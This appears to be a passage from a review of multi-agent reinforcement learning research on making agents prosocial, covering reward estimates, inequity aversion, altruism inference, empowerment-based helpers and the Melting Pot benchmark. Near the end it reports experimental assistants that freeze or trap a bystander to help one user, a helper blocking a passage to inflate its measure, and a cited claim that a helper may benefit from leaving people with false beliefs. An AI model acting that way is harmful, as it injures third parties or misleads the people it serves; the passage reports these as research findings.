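In Self-Referenced Reward, one of two ways to use the estimates, an agent adds the social term to its environment reward and learns from the sum, as in earlier work.

Self-Referenced Advantage leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent updates its policy. An agent trained by PPO has a critic, a network that predicts its future return from its current observation. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more likely. The size of this surprise is the action's advantage. Self-Referenced Advantage calculates a similar score for each co-player, by applying the agent's own critic to the co-player's observations:

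estimated reward + γ × value of next observation − value of current observation

Suppose an agent cleans the river while a co-player waits in the field. The critic assigns the co-player's view a value of 10 before new apples appear and 12 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the score for that step is 0 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88, even though nobody has eaten anything yet. The agent combines such scores over later steps, adds them to its own advantage, and becomes more likely to clean. It first rescales all scores to a similar range so that a beam penalty of 50 doesn't outweigh the other scores.

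The benevolent term can work in either the reward or the policy update, but inequity aversion works well only in the reward. There, being ahead lowers the agent's return, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the scores of those behind it, so the agent has no loss to avoid. In Escape Room, agents with inequity aversion in the policy update never got out.

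#### Giving credit for rewards still to come

Smoothed traces count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river appears badly off even if it is about to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a version of Self-Referenced Reward with a look-ahead, which adds the critic's value of the co-player's next observation to the co-player's trace. They multiply this value by

(1 − γ) / (1 − γλ)

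where λ sets how quickly old rewards fade from the trace. The factor puts past and future on the same scale. For an agent that always earns r per step, the trace settles at r/(1 − γλ) and the value is r/(1 − γ), so the scaled value equals the trace.

Suppose an eater has a trace of 8 and a cleaner has 0. The eater's patch is almost bare, so its scaled look-ahead is only 3, while the cleaner's is 9. Adding these to the traces gives 11 and 9, which shrinks the gap from 8 to 2. An inequity-averse eater then has much less reason to stop eating.

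In Escape Room, the look-ahead also gets learning started for the benevolent and SVO terms. If no agent ever reaches an open door, the reward model has no example of the 10 points for doing so, and the social term is zero everywhere. The critic's value estimates still differ between positions, which is enough to start agents pulling the lever.

### Results in the three games

Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Escape Room for 500,000 steps. They trained five in Clean Up and seven in Harvest for 5 million steps. Each agent learned separately with PPO and shared nothing with the others. The researchers chose the settings on three random seeds, then trained agents from scratch on eight others. They compared these agents with selfish ones and with agents that received their co-players' true rewards.

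In Escape Room, inequity-averse agents using estimates in the reward reached the highest possible total, 17, on all eight seeds. Benevolent agents using estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7. At least one version using estimates also reached the highest possible total for every group size tested, from two to twelve agents. But with five or more agents, only two or three of the 16 versions came within 10% of that total, so a designer can't assume a version that works for one group size will work for another.

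The table shows average results for the other two games, with settings chosen for collective return.

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest | Clean Up: Nash welfare | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest | Harvest: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 416 | 9 | 36 |
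| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 | −1,604 | −522 | 15 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |

In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents with estimates produced about 12% less than the benevolent agents with true rewards. The 95% intervals overlap (±93 and ±289), so the real difference could be smaller or larger. The groups differed much more clearly in how they shared the apples, as the poorest inequity-averse agent got 252 and the poorest benevolent agent got none.

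Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that cleans seem too far behind. In the tuning runs, agents given true rewards stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so the researchers had to use a weak one.

However, the look-ahead probably explains most of the difference. Without it, the inequity-averse agents that used estimates produced only about half as much, less than the agents with true rewards. A fairer comparison would give both groups the look-ahead.

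The look-ahead doesn't improve results with every social term. In Clean Up, benevolent agents using estimates in the reward collected about 290 fewer apples with the look-ahead than without it, because they were rewarded for benefits that hadn't happened yet.

#### Why Harvest was harder

In Harvest, benevolent agents whose policy update included estimates of how well their co-players were doing collected twice as many apples as selfish agents, and ate them at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish agents. When a benevolent agent strips a patch, its critic assigns lower values to its co-players' positions, which makes stripping patches less likely. Agents given their co-players' true rewards still produced more, with 657 for the benevolent term and 744 for the SVO mixture.

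The reward estimates were probably weakest in Harvest. A separate reward model was slow to learn from the game's large images, so Mohamed and colleagues attached a small one to features the policy had learned for choosing actions. The beam also made rewards harder to estimate. Under squared error, failing to predict a beam hit of −50 counts 2,500 times as much as failing to predict an apple worth 1, so the model learns mainly about the beam.

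Inequity-averse agents that saw others' true rewards ended with a total of −1,935, which is so low that only the beam can explain it. The cause was probably envy, which had improved the harvest in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, because agents that see true rewards can see every gap between their own rewards and others'.

The average of −1,935 has a 95% interval of ±4,576, so the damage varied widely between runs. Damage also occurred when benevolent agents used estimates in the reward instead of true rewards, with an average of −1,604 and a similar spread. When settings were chosen for Nash welfare instead, the benevolent agents using estimates stayed peaceful but did no better than selfish ones.

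Nash welfare is also a poor measure of cooperation here, because the highest score, 42, came from agents whose extra term depended only on their own past rewards.

### Who bears the cost of cooperation

Some agent has to clean the river or pull the lever, but the rules of the games don't assign these jobs to anyone. In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

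This split was the usual outcome. Mohamed and colleagues compared nine combinations of social term and method in Clean Up. In eight of them, the two poorest agents did 71% to 100% of the cleaning. Where the poorest agent ended with almost nothing, its return had stopped rising within the first 2 million steps.

Inequity-averse agents that used estimates in the reward with the look-ahead were the exception. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% if all five had cleaned equally. In groups of seven, inequity-averse agents using estimates without the look-ahead also shared well, with the two poorest doing 34% of the cleaning and getting 24% of the apples. With the benevolent term in the policy update, the two poorest did 86% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples.

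In Harvest, one of the seven benevolent agents with true rewards took about 560 of the group's 657 apples, and most of the others were worse off than in a selfish group.

An unequal result is unavoidable within an episode of Escape Room. The agents could have taken turns pulling the lever over many episodes, but the same three always pulled it.

#### Keeping a record across episodes

To spread the cost, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a standing ledger, a running average of every agent's return per episode. The agent uses its own true returns and its estimates of the others'. From these averages it calculates how far ahead it has been:

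ahead = average lead over the others / (average lead + size of own average + average size of the others')

It then reduces any positive reward by κ times this fraction of the reward. Suppose two agents always leave and average 10, while three always pull the lever and average −1. Each agent that leaves leads the other four by an average of (0 + 11 + 11 + 11)/4 = 8.25, so its fraction is 8.25/(8.25 + 10 + 3.25), or about 0.38. With κ = 4, the 10 points for leaving are worth about −5.3 to it, so it does better to let someone else leave.

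With the ledger and κ = 1, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever on all eight seeds. The poorest agent gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell to 13.1, about a quarter below the optimum.

The loss came from poor coordination. An episode ends well at the first step only if exactly three of the five agents pull, and the agents chose independently. Each pulled at the first step with probability 0.35, so the chance of exactly three pulling was 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the observed frequency.

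Mohamed and colleagues tested whether better information would help benevolent agents. They showed the agents how far ahead they were, and replaced the private ledgers with a shared one of true returns. Neither change made much difference. The agents knew roughly who had made sacrifices in the past but had no way to agree on who should make the next one.

The ledger also has to start late, because cooperation would never form if it penalised the first agent to earn anything. It stayed off until some agent averaged more than 2 points per episode. In Clean Up, where cleaning is continuous work, none of the 24 ledger settings gave a clear improvement.

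### Where the estimates or the look-ahead fail

In those experiments, every agent observed the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also retrained the agents in Clean Up and Harvest with views of 15 × 15 squares. To judge how well a co-player was doing, an agent then had to interpret a small view of the map from a position it might never have occupied.

Benevolent agents whose policy update used estimates of how well others were doing collected about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, as many as with the full view, and 646 in Harvest, where selfish agents collected 187. Adding memory raised their Clean Up total to 1,725 and their Nash welfare to 224, the highest of any agents in that setting.

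The inequity-averse agents that had shared so well in Clean Up now collected nothing. Their reward estimates were not the problem, since the correlation with true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99. Further runs identified the look-ahead as the cause:

| Inequity-averse agents in Clean Up, partial view | Apples |
|---|---|
| Estimates, with look-ahead | 0 |
| Estimates, without look-ahead | 111 |
| True rewards, with look-ahead | 0 |
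| True rewards, without look-ahead | 573 |

The critic has learned to value the agent's own observations, but a co-player's window may show a very different scene. If the critic undervalues that window, the agent calculates that it is far ahead of the co-player and stops eating. This look-ahead is therefore risky when agents see only their surroundings, even if the reward estimates are accurate.

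Self-Referenced Advantage averages the scores of all co-players, so an action's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using it earned at least two thirds of the optimum in groups of up to ten, but nothing in groups of twelve. Inequity-averse agents whose reward included the estimates still reached the optimum in groups of twelve. The computation also grows with the square of the group size, because every agent has to evaluate every other.

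#### Agents that value the same thing differently

Self-referenced estimates are wrong when agents have different tastes. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Clean Up by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three. Each agent used its own value for every apple when estimating how well the others were doing.

Agents using estimates still divided the returns more evenly than those with true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 instead of 117. But none of the agents divided the apples according to how much each valued them. The two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

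A group maximising its total would leave more apples to these two, and a group equalising returns would leave them fewer. Agents that received the true rewards did neither, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong estimates would harm agents that respond to such differences. The method can't work for agents that get their rewards from entirely different events, because an agent can't recognise a reward it has never had.

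### Inferring how altruistic an agent is

Self-referenced estimates let an agent judge how well a co-player is doing, but not whether the co-player cares about anyone else. The agent has to infer that from the co-player's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for the reward that best explains the observed actions.

Traffic researchers have estimated how considerate a driver is by inferring the driver's social value orientation (SVO) angle from observed driving. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) looks for the angle whose predicted trajectories best fit a human driver's actual ones. *SocialTraj* (2025) also infers the angle from a vehicle's observed path. It fixes the form of the reward in advance, with terms for safety, efficiency and comfort, so only the angle has to be estimated.

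The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know what the agents want either. A cook who passes a tomato to a colleague may want to help, or may simply want the soup made. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover both the agent's own reward and its altruism level λ, assuming that it maximises

own reward + λ × others' average reward

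A selfish agent has λ = 0, one that counts others' average reward as much as its own has λ = 1, and one that is rewarded for harming others has a negative λ. If α is the weight on others, then λ = α/(1 − α), so λ = 0.25 corresponds to α = 0.2.

The method assumes that agents know one another's rewards, as people who are familiar with each other might. It also assumes that each agent is equally altruistic toward all others, that its own reward depends only on its own action and the state of the game, and that it acts nearly optimally, with some randomness.

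#### Why the observer needs several groups

An observer who watches only one group can't tell a reward with a potential-based bonus from one without it, because such bonuses leave behaviour unchanged. This is true even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is. But an action's consequences depend on the other agents, so a bonus that changes nothing in one group would generally change behaviour in another. Seeing an agent with different partners therefore lets the observer rule out rewards with such bonuses.

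Observing agents in different groups also lets the observer distinguish their altruism from their own rewards. If the observer doubles its estimate of one agent's altruism, it can still explain that agent's behaviour by halving its estimates of what the others gain. But the others' behaviour also depends on their own rewards, so the halved estimates predict it incorrectly.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can recover agents' altruism levels exactly, and their rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough. One extra agent makes this possible with only three groups. In a two-player game between A and B, for example, adding agent C lets the observer watch A with B, B with C, and A with C. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' equilibrium behaviour perfectly, and its condition on how much the groups differ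 is hard to check with real data.

#### Tests in random games and a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis' main method first estimates which policies could plausibly have produced the observed actions. It then searches for rewards and altruism levels under which each agent's policy is close to a good, slightly random response to the others' policies. This avoids solving the whole game for every candidate reward. On one set of games, it took about 6 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for their other method, which does solve the game each time.

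The method was tested on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recorded episodes and altruism levels from −5 to 5. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Two existing methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

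Villin and Dimitrakakis then built a small kitchen game with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef was rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All were selfish or slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. They used the method to infer each chef's preferences from 1,000 recorded episodes, then replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to values from −8 to 8.

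Although the recordings contained no kind behaviour, the new partner acted almost exactly like one that knew the true rewards, and the remaining chef benefited as the partner became more altruistic. When an existing method, MAMQL, inferred the rewards instead, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the partner was putting more weight on a mistaken estimate of what the chef wanted.

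These were small simulations, with artificial chefs that followed the model's assumptions. Inference became difficult when the agents acted too randomly or too predictably, and the altruism estimates were more sensitive to the method's settings than the reward estimates were. The model also assumes that each agent's altruism is constant, which excludes reciprocity. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators would seem kind in one group and selfish or hostile in another.

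#### Using the inference during play

An agent can also make such inferences while playing. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Each agent keeps many guesses about its partner, each specifying how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent its choices are, and how much weight it gives to others. After every round, the agent relies more on the guesses that predicted the partner's move well.

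When both players placed the same weight on each other's payoff, they cooperated in about half of all rounds at a weight of 0.4 and in over 80% at 0.5. This fits the calculated threshold of 0.4. Inferring the partner's character made only a modest difference near this threshold, and selfish agents that could infer it still defected.

Correctly inferring that a partner was selfish did not protect kind agents, because Albarracin and colleagues kept each agent's weight on others' welfare fixed, so the inference gave the agent no reason to stop cooperating. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner, and the partner earned 5 points more in every round.

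## Rewarding help when the other agent's goal is unknown

A household robot rarely knows exactly what the people around it want, and they may not be able to tell it. Researchers have tried four ways to make an agent helpful without first working out the other agent's goal. The helper can average over goals the other agent might have, give that agent more options, judge that agent's situation by the helper's own values, or treat that agent's bodily needs as the helper's own.

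Suppose a robot is in a kitchen with food, and a person is in the next room behind a closed door. Opening the door reduces the robot's own reward by 1. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the person is hungry, in which case getting into the kitchen is worth 10 to them. Otherwise they want to stay and read, which is worth 4 whether the door is open or closed. A selfish robot leaves the door closed.

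### Caring about others' future returns

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, study an agent that uses a shared space before others do, like a student cooking in a communal kitchen. The agent has a list of possible value functions, each with a probability. A value function V gives the return someone can expect from each state of the environment. At every step the agent receives its own reward, multiplied by α₁. When it finishes, in state s′, it also receives

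γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If both are 1, others' expected return counts as much as the agent's own.

In the door example, opening the door raises the person's expected return from 2.8 to 5.8. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the robot therefore opens it if α₂ is above 1/3.

Another version uses the lowest of the possible values instead of the average. That value is 0 with the door closed and 4 with it open, so the robot opens the door if α₂ is above 0.25, however unlikely the person is to be hungry. A third version penalises harm but does not reward improvements, so the robot never gives up reward to open the door, though it has a reason not to shut one that was already open.

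In a 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues try to protect the worst-off agent by multiplying each agent's expected return by that agent's caring coefficient and rewarding the learner for the lowest result. Raising a coefficient can backfire when returns are positive. Suppose two people expect returns of 4 and 6. If both coefficients are 1, the learner helps the person with 4. If the designer doubles that person's coefficient, their result becomes 8 and the learner helps the better-off person instead. The coefficients work as intended when returns are negative, as in games where each step gives a reward of −1.

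In the 2022 kitchen experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their agent with a selfish one and with one that considered only tasks it might later do itself.

| Task | Selfish agent | Agent that considers its own future tasks | Considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Leaves the fridge open, so the next cook can't finish | Closes the fridge (1 extra step) | Closes the fridge (1 extra step) |
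| Peanut | Leaves the kitchen contaminated, so the next cook can't finish | Cleans (1 extra step), but the next cook has an allergy and still can't finish | Disinfects (2 extra steps), so the next cook can finish |
| Salt | Doesn't put the salt back, so the next cook can't finish | Uses a high shelf (1 extra step), which costs the shorter next cook a step | Puts the salt within reach (1 extra step) |
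| Cookies | Leaves the oven off | Turns the oven on (1 extra step), saving the next cook 2 steps | Turns the oven on (1 extra step), saving the next cook 2 steps |

The considerate agent did best because it accounted for the next cook's height and allergy. But it knew the next cook's value function for certain, so these tests don't show how well the method works when the goal is unknown.

A separate example included uncertainty. Six agents at different entrances all wanted to play with one doll, and the first agent had to decide where to leave it. When it used the average value, it left the doll close to most of the others. When it used the lowest value, it minimized the doll's distance from the furthest agent. When only harm counted, it left the doll where it was, since moving the doll would have made one agent worse off.

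The best caring coefficient, α₂, is often small. In a game from the preprint, two agents share one key, and each needs it to build a box. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 units of reward from the first to the second and leaves the group no better off. In a version where the agents take turns, an agent with a high coefficient also carried materials for the next one, and lost more reward than the other gained.

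The main practical difficulty is obtaining the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing but tested none of these. Another flaw is that the agent receives the social term only when it finishes, so it may avoid finishing if others' expected returns are negative. The researchers proved that this can't happen under the averaging version if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent is able to finish.

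### Giving the other agent more choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, do without a list of goals. They reward a helper for increasing the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach, because having more options is useful for most goals. They measure choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
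- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much cheaper to calculate.

Suppose the person in the example might end up on any of four squares with the door closed, or any of eight with it open, all equally likely. Opening the door doubles discrete choice and raises entropic choice from 2 bits to 3. A helper rewarded only for choice opens the door however much effort it takes. A designer who also subtracts points for effort has to decide how many points a bit is worth. The gain in choice is the same whether the person needs food or is just wandering, so the helper may spend effort on opening options that the person doesn't want.

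Franzmeyer and colleagues built a similar task, in which the leader's apple is behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to stand there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the options the leader would have later, and otherwise left the door closed.

In a second task, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a narrow passage. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead but valued later choice highly blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few places to go, so keeping the leader out increased its measured choice but stopped it from reaching the apple. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), opened the door in the first task only when it looked 2 to 5 steps ahead, and left the passage clear in the second only when it looked 1 or 2 steps ahead. Of the settings tested, only 2 steps worked for both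 tasks.

The approach did better in larger games. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when its three helpers were rewarded for the leader's choice than when they shared its reward. This may be because choice changes at every step, while the leader's main penalty comes only when a pursuer catches it.

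However, in both games the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy. The helper didn't know the leader's goal, but its reward depended on information that an observer would have to estimate. Immediate choice can also be a misleading measure, because an agent that knows exactly what to do has a low-entropy policy, which counts as little choice.

#### From choice to control

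Later work has mostly used empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. A passenger on a bus with a random route could end up in many places but has little empowerment, because the passenger can't choose among them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates empowerment by comparing predictions of the future made with and without knowing the person's current action. If knowing the action doubles the predicted probability of the next state, from 0.25 to 0.5, the helper receives a reward of 1 bit. In a grid with two movable blocks, this method eventually did as well as AvE. With five or more blocks, it did much better, while AvE did worse than a helper acting at random.

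The method also helped a simulated cook in the video game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with a helper using this method, 69 with a random helper, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with AvE. The experiments didn't test Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures, so it is still unknown how well those work in such games.

Empowerment can still conflict with what people want. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but a helper shouldn't try to stop them from having one. The mathematical link between empowerment and reward in the 2024 work relies on the assumption that people's goals are spread evenly over all states, which rules out a strong preference for family life over travel.

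*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write code only while a language model can predict what comes next. It fills in routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

Designers can also measure the other agent's power to achieve goals on a list, but the list may distort the result. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that some goals come in many more variations than others. If a robot's list has separate entries for making tea, coffee and toast but only one for reading, the robot will overvalue opening the kitchen door. One remedy is to count every possible state as a goal.

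A helper may even gain by leaving people with false beliefs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes two people who are each more likely to cooperate if they expect the other to defect. Their total power is probably highest when both wrongly expect defection.

### Judging the other's situation by one's own values

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, follow the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. Their agent first learns the value of its own situation in the usual way. It then imagines swapping places with the other agent and applies the same values there. A second network learns to choose actions by

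β × own value + (1 − β) × own value in the other's place

where β is the agent's selfishness.

Suppose the kitchen also contains a charger worth 5 to the robot, which the robot can reach whether the door is open or closed. If the robot imagines itself in the person's place behind the door, opening the door is worth 5, so it does so when 5(1 − β) exceeds β, which means β is below about 0.83. It opens the door even if the person wants to read. Without the charger, the robot assigns the kitchen no value and leaves a hungry person shut in.

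Mohamed and colleagues' self-referenced estimates also apply an agent's own values to another agent, but use that agent's actual observations. Bussmann and colleagues had to construct the swapped view by hand, even when the other agent was out of sight.

A test of the method used a robot and a cat that moved at random. Each could harm the other in a collision, and the robot received 1 point for every step it survived. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. The method works here because both agents are vulnerable to the same thing.

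In a second game, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less than the one before. If the robot took all nine, the total value was 5.4, but a split of five and four was worth 7.4. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

To keep the robot from projecting its tastes onto others, Bussmann and colleagues suggest applying only its negative rewards to them, since different agents are more likely to share dangers than pleasures. This would protect the cat but give the robot no reason to open the door for the sake of the charger.

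*EMOTE* (2023) instead infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour and adds them to the learner's own in a weighted sum. In one test game, only the learner can open a door, and pressing the button that opens it reduces the learner's own reward. The approach allows for different preferences, but it reintroduces the problem of inferring what the other agent wants.

### Treating another's needs as one's own

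Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give agents bodies to look after. Each agent has an energy level and a drive D, which increases as the level moves away from its target. Reward comes from reducing the drive. To make one agent care about another, they couple the two drives:

D = own drive + w × partner's drive

with w = 0.5. The formula is a social term like those in earlier experiments. Relative to the agent's own needs, its partner's count half as much, so the weight on others is α = 1/3.

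In the door example, suppose hunger adds 4 to the person's drive and opening the door adds 1 to the robot's. If a meal would satisfy the person completely, opening the door reduces the coupled drive by 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so the robot opens it. If hunger adds only 1, the robot leaves the door closed. It also leaves the door closed if the person wants to fetch a book from the kitchen, because it responds only to the needs its designer included.

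The first experiment was based on studies of food sharing in capuchin monkeys. One agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other source of food. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent over 20 runs each. One version could see the partner's energy level, one had the coupled drive, one had both features, and one had neither.

Only agents with coupled drives learned to share reliably. Agents that could only see their partner's need let the partner go hungry, even though the episode ended if either agent stayed low on energy for ten steps. This is probably because their reward comes from reducing a need, so an agent whose needs are already met gains nothing by making the episode last longer.

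Agents with coupled drives passed food more selectively when they could see their partner's energy. When they couldn't see it, they passed food very often, whether or not the partner was hungry. The same pattern appeared when an agent had to carry food along a row of five squares. In an open field, where agents could become too weak to move and then needed a partner to feed them, only agents with coupled drives learned to help.

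Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and showed only an outward expression of it, like a facial expression. Each agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner. With a trained decoder, pairs in the row of squares survived roughly 350 steps when the agent observed its partner without the coupled drive, about 2,100 with the coupled drive alone, and about 2,600 to 2,800 with both. The decoder worked on the partner because both agents expressed their needs in exactly the same way.

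Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same difference in a small hand-built agent that plans instead of learning. With its own energy at 0.55 and its partner's at 0.20, the agent ate the food if the coupling weight was below about 0.91 and passed it on if the weight was higher. When Sanyal gave the agent incorrect information about the partner's energy, it stopped helping.

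Stronger coupling did not always save the partner. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch and carry food, a coupling weight of 0.25 was enough when energy use was low, but when energy use was medium or high, the agent did not rescue the partner in time at any weight up to 1.

As Sanyal acknowledges, the partner's need could not affect the observing agent's choices, so the agent's failure to help follows from the design. Observation can matter in other games. Baker's agents could earn something in return for cooperating, so they learned to cooperate selectively by watching what their partners did.

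*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes another way that helping can arise. An agent that seeks freedom of action includes a pet's state in its model of the world, and it gives up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more, without any explicit reward for the pet's welfare. The pet's movement still affects the agent's objective, so the agent is closer to being affected by the pet's state than to merely observing it.

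### Helping one agent at another's expense

An agent that cares about one person may harm someone else. In an example by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest route crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 with each crossing. When the first agent gives the second agent's welfare a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, because another crossing would reduce its objective by 10 × 20 = 200. The fence forces the third agent to take the longer route too, and the group has given up 50 to prevent a loss of 20.

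In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often this kind of harm occurs. They trained assistants to help one user in small grids that also contained a bystander. In each of 400 random layouts, they checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with harm, assistant rewarded for user's empowerment | Layouts with harm, assistant rewarded for user's inferred goal |
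|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so to keep it out of the user's way. Freezing it was less useful to assistants rewarded for empowerment, probably because their estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Other assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or left it trapped behind a box. The trapped bystander counts as harmed because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the percentages include failures to help as well as active interference.

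The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this, with equal weights, in 106 layouts where rewarding the assistant only for the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

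## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate after training together may have learned to cooperate only with one another. An agent whose co-players never defect gets no practice in dealing with defectors, and an agent doesn't need to learn to clean the river if a co-player always does it. High returns in training can hide these weaknesses, including the split into workers and eaters found among uniform altruists.

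### How Melting Pot works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of tests in which agents play a familiar game with some bots they have never encountered. Researchers can train the agents in the game however they like before the test. The tests measure how well the agents perform with these new co-players without learning any further, which is called zero-shot generalisation.

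A maker of self-driving cars faces the same problem, because it doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot has three main kinds of test:

- **Visitor mode.** The strangers outnumber the tested agents, which have to fit in with the strangers' way of playing.
- **Resident mode.** The tested agents outnumber the strangers, so the question is whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers.
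- **Universalisation mode.** Every player is a copy of the same tested agent. There are no strangers, but the test exposes specialists. If the copied agent only eats apples, nobody cleans the river.

Leibo and colleagues trained the bots with special rewards and combined the resulting behaviours with simple rules. In Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some bots cooperate until their partners have defected against them twice, then defect against everyone.

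The main score is the average environment reward of the tested agents, leaving out the strangers. To compare scores across games, the researchers rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained on the test itself.

During the test, agents lack any information that was available only in training. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, which could see everyone's smoothed rewards in training, would have to act without seeing those rewards.

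### Individual and collective reward compared

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms: A3C, V-MPO (a newer general-purpose method) and OPRE (designed for games with several agents). In one version of each algorithm, agents learned from their own reward, and in another they learned from the group's average reward. The researchers trained each version once in each of 21 games, for a billion steps per run, but left out the group-reward versions in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

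Overall, agents trained on collective reward scored lower with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on individual reward. The table shows the average return per tested agent in three games, with individual reward listed before collective reward.

| Game and partners | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, trained together | 7.1 / 20.0 | 7.3 / 18.6 | 7.1 / 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting cooperators | 30.9 / 5.7 | 21.3 / 6.0 | 28.2 / 5.5 |
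| Prisoner's Dilemma, hosting two defectors | 7.4 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 6.2 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
| Stag Hunt, trained together | 29.8 / 26.0 | 26.8 / 25.4 | 29.5 / 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting stag hunters | 34.2 / 20.9 | 29.8 / 18.1 | 34.1 / 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters | 28.6 / 6.6 | 20.8 / 3.7 | 26.4 / 2.4 |
| Clean Up, trained together | 0 / 36.9 | 0 / 188.6 | 0 / 72.8 |
| Clean Up, copies of one agent | 0 / 20.9 | 0.9 / 13.5 | 0 / 16.7 |
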